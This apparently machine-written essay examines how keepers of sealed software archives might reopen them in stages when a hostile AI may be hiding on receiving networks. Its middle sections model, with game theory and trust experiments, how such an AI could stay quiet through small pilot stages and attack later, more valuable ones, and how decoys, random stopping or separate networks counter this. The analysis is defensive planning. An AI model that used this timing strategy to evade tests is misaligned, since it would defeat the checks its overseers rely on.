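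CrowdStrike now tries each update on a small test group, then sends it to successively larger groups, called rings. After each ring it waits and collects data, and it withdraws the update if it finds a problem. SecurityWeek reported that a company vice-president described this system to a US House subcommittee. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can now set a later schedule for critical machines than for test machines, or keep a machine on a particular version. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that security companies in its partner programme must now release updates in rings and monitor the results. Microsoft is also developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, so that a fault in one does less damage to the machine.

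Key-holders could run the contact test in rings too, starting with one machine at one site and expanding to ten, then a hundred. Machines that were offline during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its faulty update were not affected. For the same reason, the key-holders should keep the other copies sealed, and most of the receiving machines disconnected, until the test is over.

A compromised machine can hide its own connections, so technicians should record its traffic with a separate device between it and the network. They should also remove its disk from time to time and compare the hashes on the checking device. The passwords and keys in the image should be made only for the test, because the AI may be able to read them.

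Rings work well against a fault like CrowdStrike's, which was accidental and appeared quickly. They offer less protection against dormant code. With five rings and a two-day wait after each, the key-holders would finish in ten days, before code that waits two weeks had activated on even the first machine. They can wait longer after the first ring, or use an isolated copy started weeks earlier to reveal code already in the image. An isolated copy can't reveal an AI in the receiving network, so the contact test needs its own long observation period.

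Passing both tests still leaves a considerable risk. Suppose the archived material and the place each have a 20% chance of being unsafe, and each test catches 70% of problems without false alarms. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one is present falls from 36% to about 13% after both tests pass. The result of the contact test applies only to the place where technicians ran it. A hospital with different machines, or a network that the AI reached by another route, needs its own contact test, though it can rely on the same isolation test.

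## What early success shows if the adversary can wait

The contact test puts archived software within reach of whatever is on the receiving network. The calculations so far have used a 70% chance that an AI on that network would give itself away. But an AI that understands what the key-holders are doing may leave the first machines alone and wait to attack a later, more valuable stage. Dormant code like that in the SolarWinds updates doesn't make this kind of decision. If the AI does wait, a clean pilot stage may be very weak evidence that later stages are safe.

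### The case for waiting

The objection rests on four premises:

1. The AI can tell that the present stage is small.
2. It expects a larger stage to follow if this one goes well.
3. If it attacks now, the key-holders will notice and reseal the archive, and it will lose the larger prize.
4. It will still be able to attack when the larger stage begins.

If all four are true, the AI does better by staying quiet. The key-holders then see 30 uneventful days, exactly as they would if there were no AI on the network.

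A simple model shows how easily the second premise can be met. Let *v1* be the AI's gain from attacking now, *v2* its gain from attacking the next stage, and *q* the chance that the next stage happens. The AI waits if

*v1* < *q* × *v2*

With *v1* = 10 and *v2* = 100, the adversary waits whenever *q* is above 0.1. Attacking immediately is the better choice only if the key-holders are more than 90% likely to abandon their plan, and few people would start a plan they were that likely to abandon.

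The third premise depends on how often the key-holders notice an attack. If they notice 70% of attacks, an AI that attacks now still has a 30% chance of being able to attack the next stage, and it waits only if *q* is above about 0.14. If they notice 10%, it never waits, because it can probably attack both stages. Better detection therefore gives the AI a stronger reason not to attack the small stage.

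The key-holders won't know whether they face an adversary that can wait. Suppose again that the chance of compromise is 20%, and that the test catches 70% of adversaries that don't wait and none that do. The last column uses the formula for a pilot stage.

| Chance that an adversary would wait | Compromises the test catches | Risk after a clean stage | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
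| 0% | 70% | 7% | 39 days |
| 50% | 35% | 14% | 20 days |
| 90% | 7% | 19% | 4 days |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | None |

Adding more small stages doesn't expose an adversary that will wait through any number of them. If 200 of every 1,000 openings involve an adversary and half of those adversaries would wait, the small stages can expose at most 100. That leaves 900 openings, of which 100 are compromised, so the risk can't fall below about 11%.

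The objection applies mainly to evidence that the AI can influence by staying quiet. A hash match on a reliable checking device means the same thing whatever the AI is planning, so the key-holders can rely on it much more than on a month in which the AI stays quiet.

### When attackers save their weapons

Human attackers face the same choice when they find a secret way into a computer system, because using it may reveal it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes such a resource with two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that it will still work later if the attacker uses it now, and persistence is the chance that it will still work later if the attacker waits.

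In one example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6, and a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. The chance that the attacker's resource survives being used (stealth) is half the chance that it survives a year unused (persistence). If persistence is only 10%, the attacker should use the resource at once, even for a 1. If persistence is certain, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. High stealth favors earlier use, since an attacker who is unlikely to lose the resource by using it has less reason to save it. If the stakes never change, as for a criminal exploiting stolen card details, the best policy is to start using the resource as soon as possible and continue for as long as possible.

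Waiting can carry little risk for an adversary. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. An AI that knew of a comparable flaw could wait out a 30-day stage with little risk of losing it. By contrast, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, was probably unlikely to stay usable for long because it relied on four previously unknown flaws, so its makers had good reason to use it soon.

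The key-holders can reduce the AI's persistence by replacing machines, changing passwords and continuing to search for it, but they can't easily measure how much they have reduced it. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin offer a rival model that they say has fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Waiting would also be less risky near an archive than in the die example. The attacker in that example doesn't know whether a 6 will come up next year or in ten years, but an AI watching a staged opening has good reason to expect the next stage to be more valuable.

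### Why economists recommend starting small

Economists who study trust are often more optimistic. If you don't know whether a partner is honest, you can start with low stakes and let a dishonest partner cheat you while you have little to lose.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, model this with a principal and an agent, such as a manager and a new employee. In each period, the manager sets the stakes anywhere from zero to a maximum, and the employee cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal brings the employee a larger, one-off gain, harms the manager and ends the relationship. Some employees gain so much from betrayal that they will eventually betray the manager, but the manager doesn't know which ones.

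An untrustworthy employee has to choose between betraying now and cooperating for one more period before betraying. Let *x* be the gain from betrayal at maximum stakes and *d* the benefit of cooperating for one period at maximum stakes. Let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received a period later. The employee is indifferent between the two choices when

next stakes / present stakes = (*x* − *d*) / (*δ* × *x*)

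If the stakes rise faster than this, the employee waits. In the paper's numerical example, *d* is 1, *δ* is about 0.905, and *x* ranges from about 11.5 to 30 among the untrustworthy employees. Those with the least to gain from betrayal wait if the stakes rise by more than about 0.9% per period, and those with the most to gain wait if the stakes rise by more than about 6.8%. Under one schedule, every untrustworthy employee betrays in the first period. Under another, with the same employees but faster-rising stakes, none betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30.

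A hostile AI presumably gains nothing from cooperating, so *d* is zero and the limit becomes 1/*δ*, or growth of about 10.5% per period. This is the same as the waiting-adversary model, with *δ* in place of *q*. The economists' result describes an impatient partner and slowly rising stakes, so it doesn't refute the objection. In the archive example, the stakes rise tenfold in one step. At 10.5% per stage, the same increase would take 24 more stages.

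The manager also has to keep to the slow schedule. If every untrustworthy employee betrays in the first period, a manager who sees cooperation will conclude that the employee is honest and want to jump to maximum stakes. An untrustworthy employee who expects the jump will cooperate in the first period and betray afterwards. Two earlier papers by Watson, which study partners who are each unsure of the other, differ on whether untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. They do in the best outcomes available in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), but not in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), where the outcome has to survive the partners' chances to renegotiate.

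Hua and Watson find that when the manager can revise the plan, the stakes rise gradually and the employees with the most to gain from betrayal reveal themselves first. The less the manager initially trusts the employees, the lower the stakes should start. In one version of the model, they start at about 30% of the maximum if a third of employees are honest, and at about 17% if a fifth are.

Key-holders would probably find it hard to keep to a slow schedule. After two stages without problems, with hospitals still waiting, somebody is likely to propose skipping the next three. An AI that expects this has a reason to let the first two stages succeed.

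### Is a hostile AI impatient?

People discount future gains because they want money now or because the relationship that produces those gains may end. Nobody knows whether a hostile AI would prefer an early success to a later one of the same size, but it might still have to hurry if people were removing it from the network.

Suppose the AI's chance of keeping its access halves every 30 days, and the next stage is certain to happen. The value of what it could attack can then almost double with each 30-day stage before the AI gains by waiting. The key-holders could increase that value tenfold in four steps, or 120 days. If the AI's chance halves only every 90 days, the value can grow by at most about 26% per stage, and a tenfold increase takes ten steps, or 300 days. In the running example, a full opening under compromise also loses 300 days, so the slower schedule could be as harmful as the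 attack it guards against, though people would have part of the archive in the meantime.

The calculation works only if the AI knows that people are removing it. If it wrongly believes it is safe, it will wait anyway, and the key-holders will have accepted the slow schedule for nothing.

In the economists' model, betrayal is also always noticed. But an AI could alter one file in an early stage and do nothing else until the key-holders had copied that file to a thousand machines. It would then have attacked early without giving up its chance at the larger prize.

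### How people behaved in experiments

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested gradual trust with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A student acting as sender chose how much to trust a receiver, who could return the trust or default. The baseline version of the game had these payoffs:

| Trust offered | Sender and receiver if the receiver returns it | Sender and receiver if the receiver defaults |
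|---|---|---|
| None | 24 and 15 (no decision to make) | – |
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another. To make receivers less patient, the experimenters also cut receivers' payoffs by a third each round. Together with the chance that play would end, this made a point in the next round worth half a point now. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

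If senders never trust a receiver again after a default, these payoffs give a selfish receiver a reason to wait, but only for a while. Defaulting on low trust earns 57 points in total, whereas returning it and defaulting on medium trust in the next round earns 65.5. At medium trust the receiver should default, because that earns 87 points and holding out for high trust earns only 83.5.

That margin is narrow and depends on the impatience built into the experiment. If receivers valued the next round at 75% of the current one, as senders did, waiting for high trust before defaulting would be worth about 130 points, compared with 117 for defaulting at medium trust. Such receivers would do better still by never defaulting, because they also profit from honest exchange, but a hostile AI would not have that reason to stay honest.

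The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts. In the first round of the baseline version, 67% of senders offered low trust. The human receivers reciprocated low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. In a questionnaire afterwards, many receivers said they had reciprocated low trust to imitate the computer, hoping the sender would offer more.

Early success was still some evidence of honesty. Receivers, including the computers, returned low trust 64% of the time and high trust 33% of the time. If everyone who would return high trust would also return low trust, about half of the receivers who returned low trust would also return high trust, compared with a third of all receivers. This estimate is rough because few senders offered high trust in the first round.

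The experimenters also ran an all-or-nothing version in which senders could offer only high trust or none. They scored the joint payoffs on a scale where 0 means no trust and 1 means full cooperation.

| Version of the game | Gradual trust | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger losses when receivers default | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gains when receivers return trust | 0.38 | 0.38 |
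| Smaller gains, and three receivers in eight always default | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Gradual trust reduced the joint payoff when people would have trusted one another anyway, and helped when many receivers were sure to default. In the second case, senders who could start small roughly broke even, while those with the all-or-nothing choice lost money on average. An opening near a hostile AI is closer to this second case.

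Two other experiments found advantages in starting small. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice, sometimes letting them choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. It starts from the idea that small first stakes can encourage cooperation if the second stakes are larger, "but not too much larger". *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov, 2021) had people play a three-round game, and found that a smaller start gave an agent a stronger incentive to behave well at first. The objection predicts this, but a dishonest agent who behaves well for two rounds still does useful work in both, and the principals earned more when the game started small than when all three rounds had equal stakes.

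None of these players resembled a hostile AI. They knew the rules, their games were short, and a default was visible at once.

### Making stages hard to tell apart

If the AI can't distinguish a small stage from a large one, it has less reason to wait. Suppose each stage has a 10% chance of being worth 100 to such an AI and is otherwise worth 10. Attacking any stage gains 19 on average. Waiting gains only *q* × 19, so the AI should attack the first stage. But the key-holders would have to accept a 10% chance of exposing the valuable material first.

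They could use decoys instead, such as a hundred computers holding the records of a fictional hospital. An AI might recognise a decoy from repetitive data or the absence of real patients, and it would have time to look for such clues. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* models an attacker who gradually learns to tell real machines from decoys. In the model, the chance of identifying a real machine after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*κt*), where *κ* is the learning rate. Rearranging the machines and decoys resets the chance to zero.

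If an attacker reaches 50% after 10 days, it reaches 87.5% after 30. Technicians could keep the attacker at or below 50% by rearranging everything every 10 days, but that would interrupt a 30-day test and might not erase everything the AI had learned. The disguise also fails once a stage serves the public, because anybody can see whether a city has running water.

Making an adversary less likely to wait would be useful even if some chance of waiting remained. In the earlier table, reducing that chance from 90% to 50% lowers the risk after a clean stage from 19% to 14%.

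### Changing the order and timing

Key-holders could also keep their schedule secret or choose dates at random. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* points out that security staff usually have to act at times that suit the business, whereas an attacker can act at any moment. Random dates would make it harder for the AI to prepare, but an AI that is already on the network and needs no preparation can wait until it sees a valuable stage begin.

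Deciding at random whether to stop altogether would affect the AI's choice more directly, because it lowers *q*. If the next stage is worth twice as much as the present one, the key-holders need at least a 50% chance of stopping to make waiting unattractive. If it is worth ten times as much, they need at least 90%. They would also have to stop if the draw went that way, even with people still waiting for computers and no sign of danger.

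The key-holders have little freedom over the order of release, because every program in the 70-component archive needs the common base. That makes the first useful release large, which weakens the AI's reason to wait. If the value to the AI is proportional to the number of components, the water-pump release is worth 46 and the whole archive 70, so the AI waits for the whole archive only if it thinks the key-holders are more than 66% likely to release the rest. But with a first stage that large, an early attack would do serious damage.

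### Limiting what a later stage can lose

A more dependable approach is to make the later prize smaller. In a note in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) suggests that governments can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes. Neither side then has a reason to save a surprise for a more important stage. He gives staged troop withdrawals as an example.

The stakes can grow from stage to stage even when every release is the same size. Suppose key-holders release material worth 10 in each of ten stages, and each stage has an 85% chance of leading to the next. If an attack can reach everything released so far, the AI could gain 10 by attacking in the first stage, 20 in the second and 60 in the sixth. Its best plan is to wait for the sixth, because after that the risk that the opening will stop outweighs the extra gain. If each release runs on a separate network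 and an attack can reach only one of them, the AI has no reason to wait beyond the first stage.

Separate networks also limit the damage if the AI waits anyway, so the key-holders don't have to guess its intentions correctly. But hospitals on separate networks can't easily exchange records. The networks would also need protection against flaws in the software they share, because an AI that knew of such a flaw could wait until every network had installed the software.

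### What a quiet stage is worth

A stage can be worth running even if it reveals nothing. Suppose a small release provides a fifth of the benefit of a full one, so that 30 days of it are worth 6 days of working systems. There is again a 20% chance that an AI is present. If it attacks the small release, people lose 20 days, compared with 300 for an attack on a full release. If the AI waits, people gain 6 days. If it attacks immediately, the expected gain is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 days, so the small release is better than nothing in either case.

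Hua and Watson find a similar trade-off for the manager. If she loses more from a betrayal than any untrustworthy employee gains, she prefers a schedule that makes all such employees betray her in the first period. If she loses less than any of them gains, she prefers them to behave well for as long as possible, because she profits from their work in the meantime. Key-holders who expect an attack on the full archive to be disastrous are like the manager in the first case, so they would rather have an early attack on the small release than a long quiet period followed by a large loss.

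The benefit of the small release doesn't justify the next step. If the key-holders think any adversary would wait, they should judge a larger release as though the quiet month had never happened. They can also keep the small release running while the rest stays sealed. That gives investigators more time to find the AI and the workshop more time to build computers, but people who need the larger release must keep waiting.

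## Releasing several independent archives in sequence

In the nine key-holders' plan, stages 3 and 4 each open a whole archive while a third archive stays sealed. If an AI waits through the early stages and attacks in stage 3, people can still rebuild from the other two archives, provided whatever ruined the first hasn't ruined them too.

### What makes archives independent

Two archives are independent if finding one spoiled gives you no reason to think worse of the other. Vaults on different continents can easily fail this test. A fire or flood could reach only one of them, but one technician might have filled all their discs on one computer in a single afternoon, so whatever spoiled one archive could have spoiled the other.

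| What the archives share | How one event could spoil them all |
|---|---|
| Source of the software | A backdoor in one compiler gets into every image |
| Date of sealing | An AI already at work that month alters all of them |
| Storage medium | Discs from one faulty batch decay together |
| Hardware | Every clean computer has the same flawed processor |
| Staff | One dishonest technician has worked in every vault |
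| Jurisdiction | One government seizes the vaults or orders them opened |
| Opening procedure | A forged order that opens one vault opens the rest |

LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) is the software behind the journal archive CLOCKSS. Its *Preservation Principles* warns that if a single piece of software, hardware platform, organisation or group of administrators controls every copy, all the copies are at risk at once.

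Suppose each of three archives has a 5% chance of contamination. If they are independent, the chance that all three are contaminated is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Adding a 2% chance of a common cause that contaminates all three raises this to about 1 in 50. A fourth archive would barely help, as with the checking devices that shared a chip, so keepers with money to spare should spend it on removing common causes before they build another vault. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* uses a model of ordinary disk storage to reach a similar conclusion, that extra copies don't help much unless they are also more independent.

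### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Keepers can hire separate staff and buy separate hardware, but it is harder to tell whether two programs have separate faults, even if different people wrote them. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program and putting the results to a vote. This method, N-version programming, works best if the teams make different mistakes.

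Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

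Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the number expected from independent programs at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Programs written far apart still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed on all of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

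Four students made the same easy mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest this may be because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or because testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, keepers who test two systems thoroughly will make both more reliable, but the two will more often share the flaws that remain.

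The experiment was limited to programs of at most about 1,000 lines that all solved one problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. The original paper claims only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless.

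Shape of Code also describes a 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who gave the old specification to AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the acceptance test.

| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
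| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

Coding agents make it much cheaper to write a second common base for an archive, but these figures suggest that two bases written by agents would share many mistakes. Both studies counted accidental errors, but a hostile AI looking for a way into two systems would presumably start where programmers tend to make mistakes.

Longer testing can't settle whether the archives fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when failures are extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that software versions fail independently. Keepers who are told "1 in 8,000" should ask what the archives have in common and plan on the larger figure.

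### How archives can audit one another

Archives with identical files can look for damage by comparing them, and LOCKSS does this through regular polls. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, describe the protocol, which they developed further in a 2005 journal article. Each library keeps its own copy of a journal and periodically checks it as follows:

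1. The library picks a random sample of other libraries that it has recently dealt with and invites them to vote.
2. Each voter receives a new challenge and computes a hash that depends on both the challenge and its copy, so it can't reuse an old answer.
3. The library compares the votes with its own copy. If nearly all agree, it does nothing until the next poll.
4. If nearly all disagree, it assumes that its copy is damaged, fetches a replacement from one of the dissenters and counts the votes again.
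5. If the vote falls between these extremes, it raises an alarm, and people investigate.

Suppose a poll has ten voters and tolerates three in the minority. If seven or more votes agree with the library's copy, the library keeps it. If three or fewer agree, the library replaces its copy. If four, five or six agree, the poll raises an alarm. An attacker who wants to plant a false copy without an alarm needs at least seven of the ten votes. An attacker who controls a third of all libraries will have at least seven votes in about 2% of polls. If those libraries voted for the false copy every time, they would set off an alarm in 42% of polls.

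A patient attacker would instead vote honestly until it was sure to win a poll. Maniatis and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker and limited how fast it could work. An attacker can damage an honest library's copy only when that library calls a poll, and it can't make the library call one sooner. With a poll every three months, it gets four chances a year at each library, however many computers it owns. In the ten-voter example, a given library would be vulnerable about once in 13 years.

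The attacker could shorten this by adding more of its own machines to the library's list of possible voters, but the protocol makes that slow too. Newcomers must cast a correct vote that isn't counted before they can cast one that is, and every vote takes a lot of computation. After each successful poll, the library drops many of the voters it just relied on and adds some from a list of institutions its staff know personally.

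In the 2003 simulations, an attacker began by seizing a third of the libraries through a software flaw, then had unlimited computing power for decades. After the initial seizure, it raised a reader's chance of getting a damaged copy by at most another 3.5%. The system usually detected an attack before the damage became irreversible, and it raised few false alarms. However, an attacker could waste the libraries' time by constantly calling polls. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005) added defences against this in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*. They found that an attacker would then do better to flood the network itself, and that the flooding would have to be intense, widespread and prolonged.

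CLOCKSS uses the protocol to check journals that no reader can see. It first loads each journal onto servers at Rice, Indiana and Stanford universities and confirms that their copies are identical. Its twelve long-term nodes then collect the journal. CLOCKSS says that in its polling, each node randomly chooses material to check and invites a random sample of the other nodes to vote.

DSHR's Blog, by LOCKSS designer David Rosenthal, reports that the Center for Research Libraries gave CLOCKSS its first perfect score for technology and security, in an audit that LOCKSS dates to 2014. The blog also reports that the LOCKSS team at Stanford operated the archive on CLOCKSS's behalf. By LOCKSS's own standard, a single team running twelve sites looks like a possible common cause of failure.

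The nodes communicate over the internet, which sealed archives can't do. Once a year, inspectors could instead take one random number to every vault. The staff would hash that number together with the archived files on a machine that never leaves the vault, and the inspectors would compare the results elsewhere. The archives shouldn't be repaired automatically, as the nodes are. With only three archives, an attacker who had altered two could use a repair to corrupt the third, so investigators should examine any disagreement.

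Hash comparison is also limited because it works only on identical files, which usually have the same origin. If the archives hold different software, inspectors can give the programs the same inputs and compare the outputs, but they'll miss any mistake the programs share. Knight and Leveson point out that researchers in two earlier experiments treated agreement as proof of a correct answer, so they could have missed shared errors. Keepers probably do best to store at least two editions, for independence, and at least two copies of each, for comparison.

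### Which archive to open first

Technicians can copy software as often as they like, so a successful first opening may remove the need for a second. The key-holders should open another archive only if the first is lost, its clean computers run out, or people need a second kind of system in case the first kind has a flaw.

The best order depends on what the archives share. Suppose A and B hold software built with the same compiler, and C holds older software built with a different one. If the key-holders open A first and find that its compiler is corrupt, they should distrust B but still have C. If they had opened C first and then A, only B would remain, and it has the same flaw as A. They should therefore open A or B first and keep C in reserve.

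Opening A also reveals more about B than about C. If A works well, B is the natural second choice. If A fails and nobody knows why, B becomes doubtful, and opening C would use up the one archive that might not have the same problem. The key-holders should then find the cause before opening another archive.

As with copies of one original, a failure should make the key-holders doubt the archives they haven't opened. If each archive has a 5% chance of being contaminated separately, and there is a 2% chance that a common cause contaminated them all, any one archive has about a 7% chance of being contaminated. If the first is contaminated, the chance for the second rises to 33%, and if the second is contaminated too, the chance for the third is 90%. Key-holders who respond to each failure by opening the next vault could use up all three before they discover what the archives had in common.

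### How long to wait between openings

If the second archive stays sealed for a while after the first is opened, a flaw they share may appear in the first archive's machines before the second is released. Waiting also does less harm once people have some working systems than it did before the first opening.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that two archives share a hidden flaw, and that losing the second to it would be as bad as 300 days without systems. Opening the second archive immediately then carries an expected loss of 6 days. Suppose too that the flaw, if there is one, has an even chance of appearing in the first archive's machines during each 20-day period, and that the key-holders keep the second archive shut if it appears. Waiting 20 days reduces the expected loss by 3 days, and waiting another 20 reduces it by a further 1.5.

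If the second archive would restore only a tenth of normal service, each 20-day wait loses the equivalent of 2 days of normal service. The first wait is worthwhile, but the second isn't. If it would restore half, each wait loses the equivalent of 10 days, and the key-holders should open the archive at once.

A waiting adversary can stay quiet through this interval too, so the interval is most useful against accidental faults and code that can't detect what the key-holders are doing.

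### When two archives disagree

If the same file has different hashes in two archives, technicians should first compare each hash with the list printed for that archive before sealing. If only one matches, the other copy probably changed after sealing. If both match, the copies already differed before sealing.

The staff of the third archive can hash their own copy without releasing anything, so the key-holders don't have to give up the reserve to settle the dispute. But a two-to-one majority is weaker evidence when the two matching archives could share an alteration. Suppose A and B have a 2% chance of sharing the same alteration, because one person prepared both, and C independently has a 5% chance of being altered. If A and B agree with each other but not with C, the majority is wrong about 28% of the time. If nothing links A and B, they are very unlikely to contain the same alteration,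 so the majority is much more reliable.

Engineers who run two programs side by side usually decide in advance on a safe response if the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system, used around Gothenburg, that turns the signals red if its two programs give different results. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the slats and flaps disconnects if its two programs disagree, and the crew can land using backup procedures. The equivalent for an archive is to stop releasing the disputed files. This is safe for the archive but less safe for the patients waiting for it, so the key-holders should hold back only the disputed files and anything that depends on them.

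### What the reserve is for

A reserve seems wasteful if the only danger is contamination before sealing, because with the same 5% and 2% figures, the first two archives are contaminated and the third is sound in only about 1 case in 430.

But most losses would probably happen during opening. If each opening has a 20% chance of ruining the archive, two openings ruin both archives in 1 case in 25, or more often if one failure makes the next more likely. Failures in opening are also easier to learn from than contamination. After losing two archives to a bad network, the key-holders can build a better network, but they can use it only if they still have an archive.

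The reserve archive should differ from the others in as many rows of the first table as possible, including the opening procedure, because an AI that watches two vaults open will learn who attends, which machines they use and how they confirm an order.

### Who can open each archive

When archives have separate vaults and staff, letting each group decide for itself raises the risk that at least one vault is opened when it should stay shut. If three groups judge independently and each has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A joint decision reduces this risk but can keep vaults shut when they should be opened.

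| Who must agree | Chance of opening when all should stay shut | Chance of opening none when one should open |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three groups | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

The last column assumes that each group also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. If all three groups rely on the same false report, they will probably make the same mistake, and a joint vote will help much less.

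*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why separate authority tends to produce too much action, even among people who want only the common good. In its model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but the action happens if even the most optimistic person alone favours it. If each person has a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, someone will take it about 40% of the time in a group of three and 50% in a group of four.

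A veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. An archive that needs every key-holder's consent could stay shut for the same reason. CLOCKSS has a weaker veto, because blocking a release takes three board members.

Discussion and a majority vote are the obvious remedies, but key-holders may not trust the telephone network enough to use either. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest rules that require no communication. One is to act only if you think a majority of the others would vote to act. Another is to let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest. This works surprisingly well in the model because nobody else's optimism can override that person. Agreeing on an order of opening in advance can have a similar effect. If every group knows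 that A opens first, the keepers of B and C have no reason to act on their own hopeful estimates.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters have often done good, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have helped in the past because other pressures made people too timid.

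Key-holders may be too timid about opening a vault, because everybody would know who opened one that the AI then ruined, while the harm from waiting would be spread over thousands of hospitals with nobody obvious to blame. Letting each group open its own vault would help with this, and also if the AI had deceived or threatened most of the key-holders. But a group that opens its vault by mistake can't take the contents back, and if the archives share software, the leak weakens the others too. The key-holders can instead allow for timidity by lowering the number of votes needed to open a vault.

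Joint authority creates its own common cause of failure, because somebody who forges the result of one vote might open every vault. To limit this risk, the keepers can decide jointly but have each vault's staff confirm the vote through their own channel, for example by meeting two key-holders in person. If each vote also named a single vault, a forger who fooled one group would get only one archive.

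## How large the quorum should be at each stage

In the plan with nine key-holders, the quorum rises from 3 to 7 over the four stages, because later stages expose more and are harder to undo. Criminal law has a well-known version of this argument.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a paper on jury voting, notes that anyone who accepts this maxim has a natural reason to require more votes for a conviction. Juries then make more mistakes overall but, if the reasoning is right, convict fewer innocent people.

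### A formula for the quorum

Suppose that each of *n* key-holders judges independently whether an opening is safe, and is right with probability *a*. A vote in favour multiplies the odds that the opening is safe by *a*/(1 − *a*), and a vote against divides them by the same amount. With *k* votes in favour and *n* − *k* against, the votes in favour lead by 2*k* − *n*. Let the loss ratio be the loss from a wrong opening divided by the gain from a right one. The key-holders should open if

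prior odds × (*a*/(1 − *a*))^(2*k* − *n*) ≥ loss ratio

The prior odds are the chance, before the vote, that the opening is safe divided by the chance that it isn't. If they are even and each key-holder is right 70% of the time, each vote in favour multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each vote against divides them by 7/3. A vote of 6 to 3 therefore gives odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. That is enough for a loss ratio of 10 but not for one of 50, which needs a vote of 7 to 2.

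With invented loss ratios for the four stages, the formula gives the quorums in the plan.

| Stage | Loss ratio | Quorum | Chance of approving a safe opening | Chance of approving an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3 of 9 | 99.6% | 54% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% |

Blackstone's ratio of ten to one corresponds to a quorum of 6 of 9. The fourth column shows how often this caution leads the key-holders to turn down a safe archive. At stage 4 they do so more than half the time, which they should accept only if a wrong opening is 50 times as bad as a right one is good.

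The formula comes from work on how people who share a goal but differ in ability should combine their votes. Nitzan and Paroush solved the basic problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). As *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates their result, each vote should be weighted by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. If everyone is equally able, the weights are equal and the votes can simply be counted.

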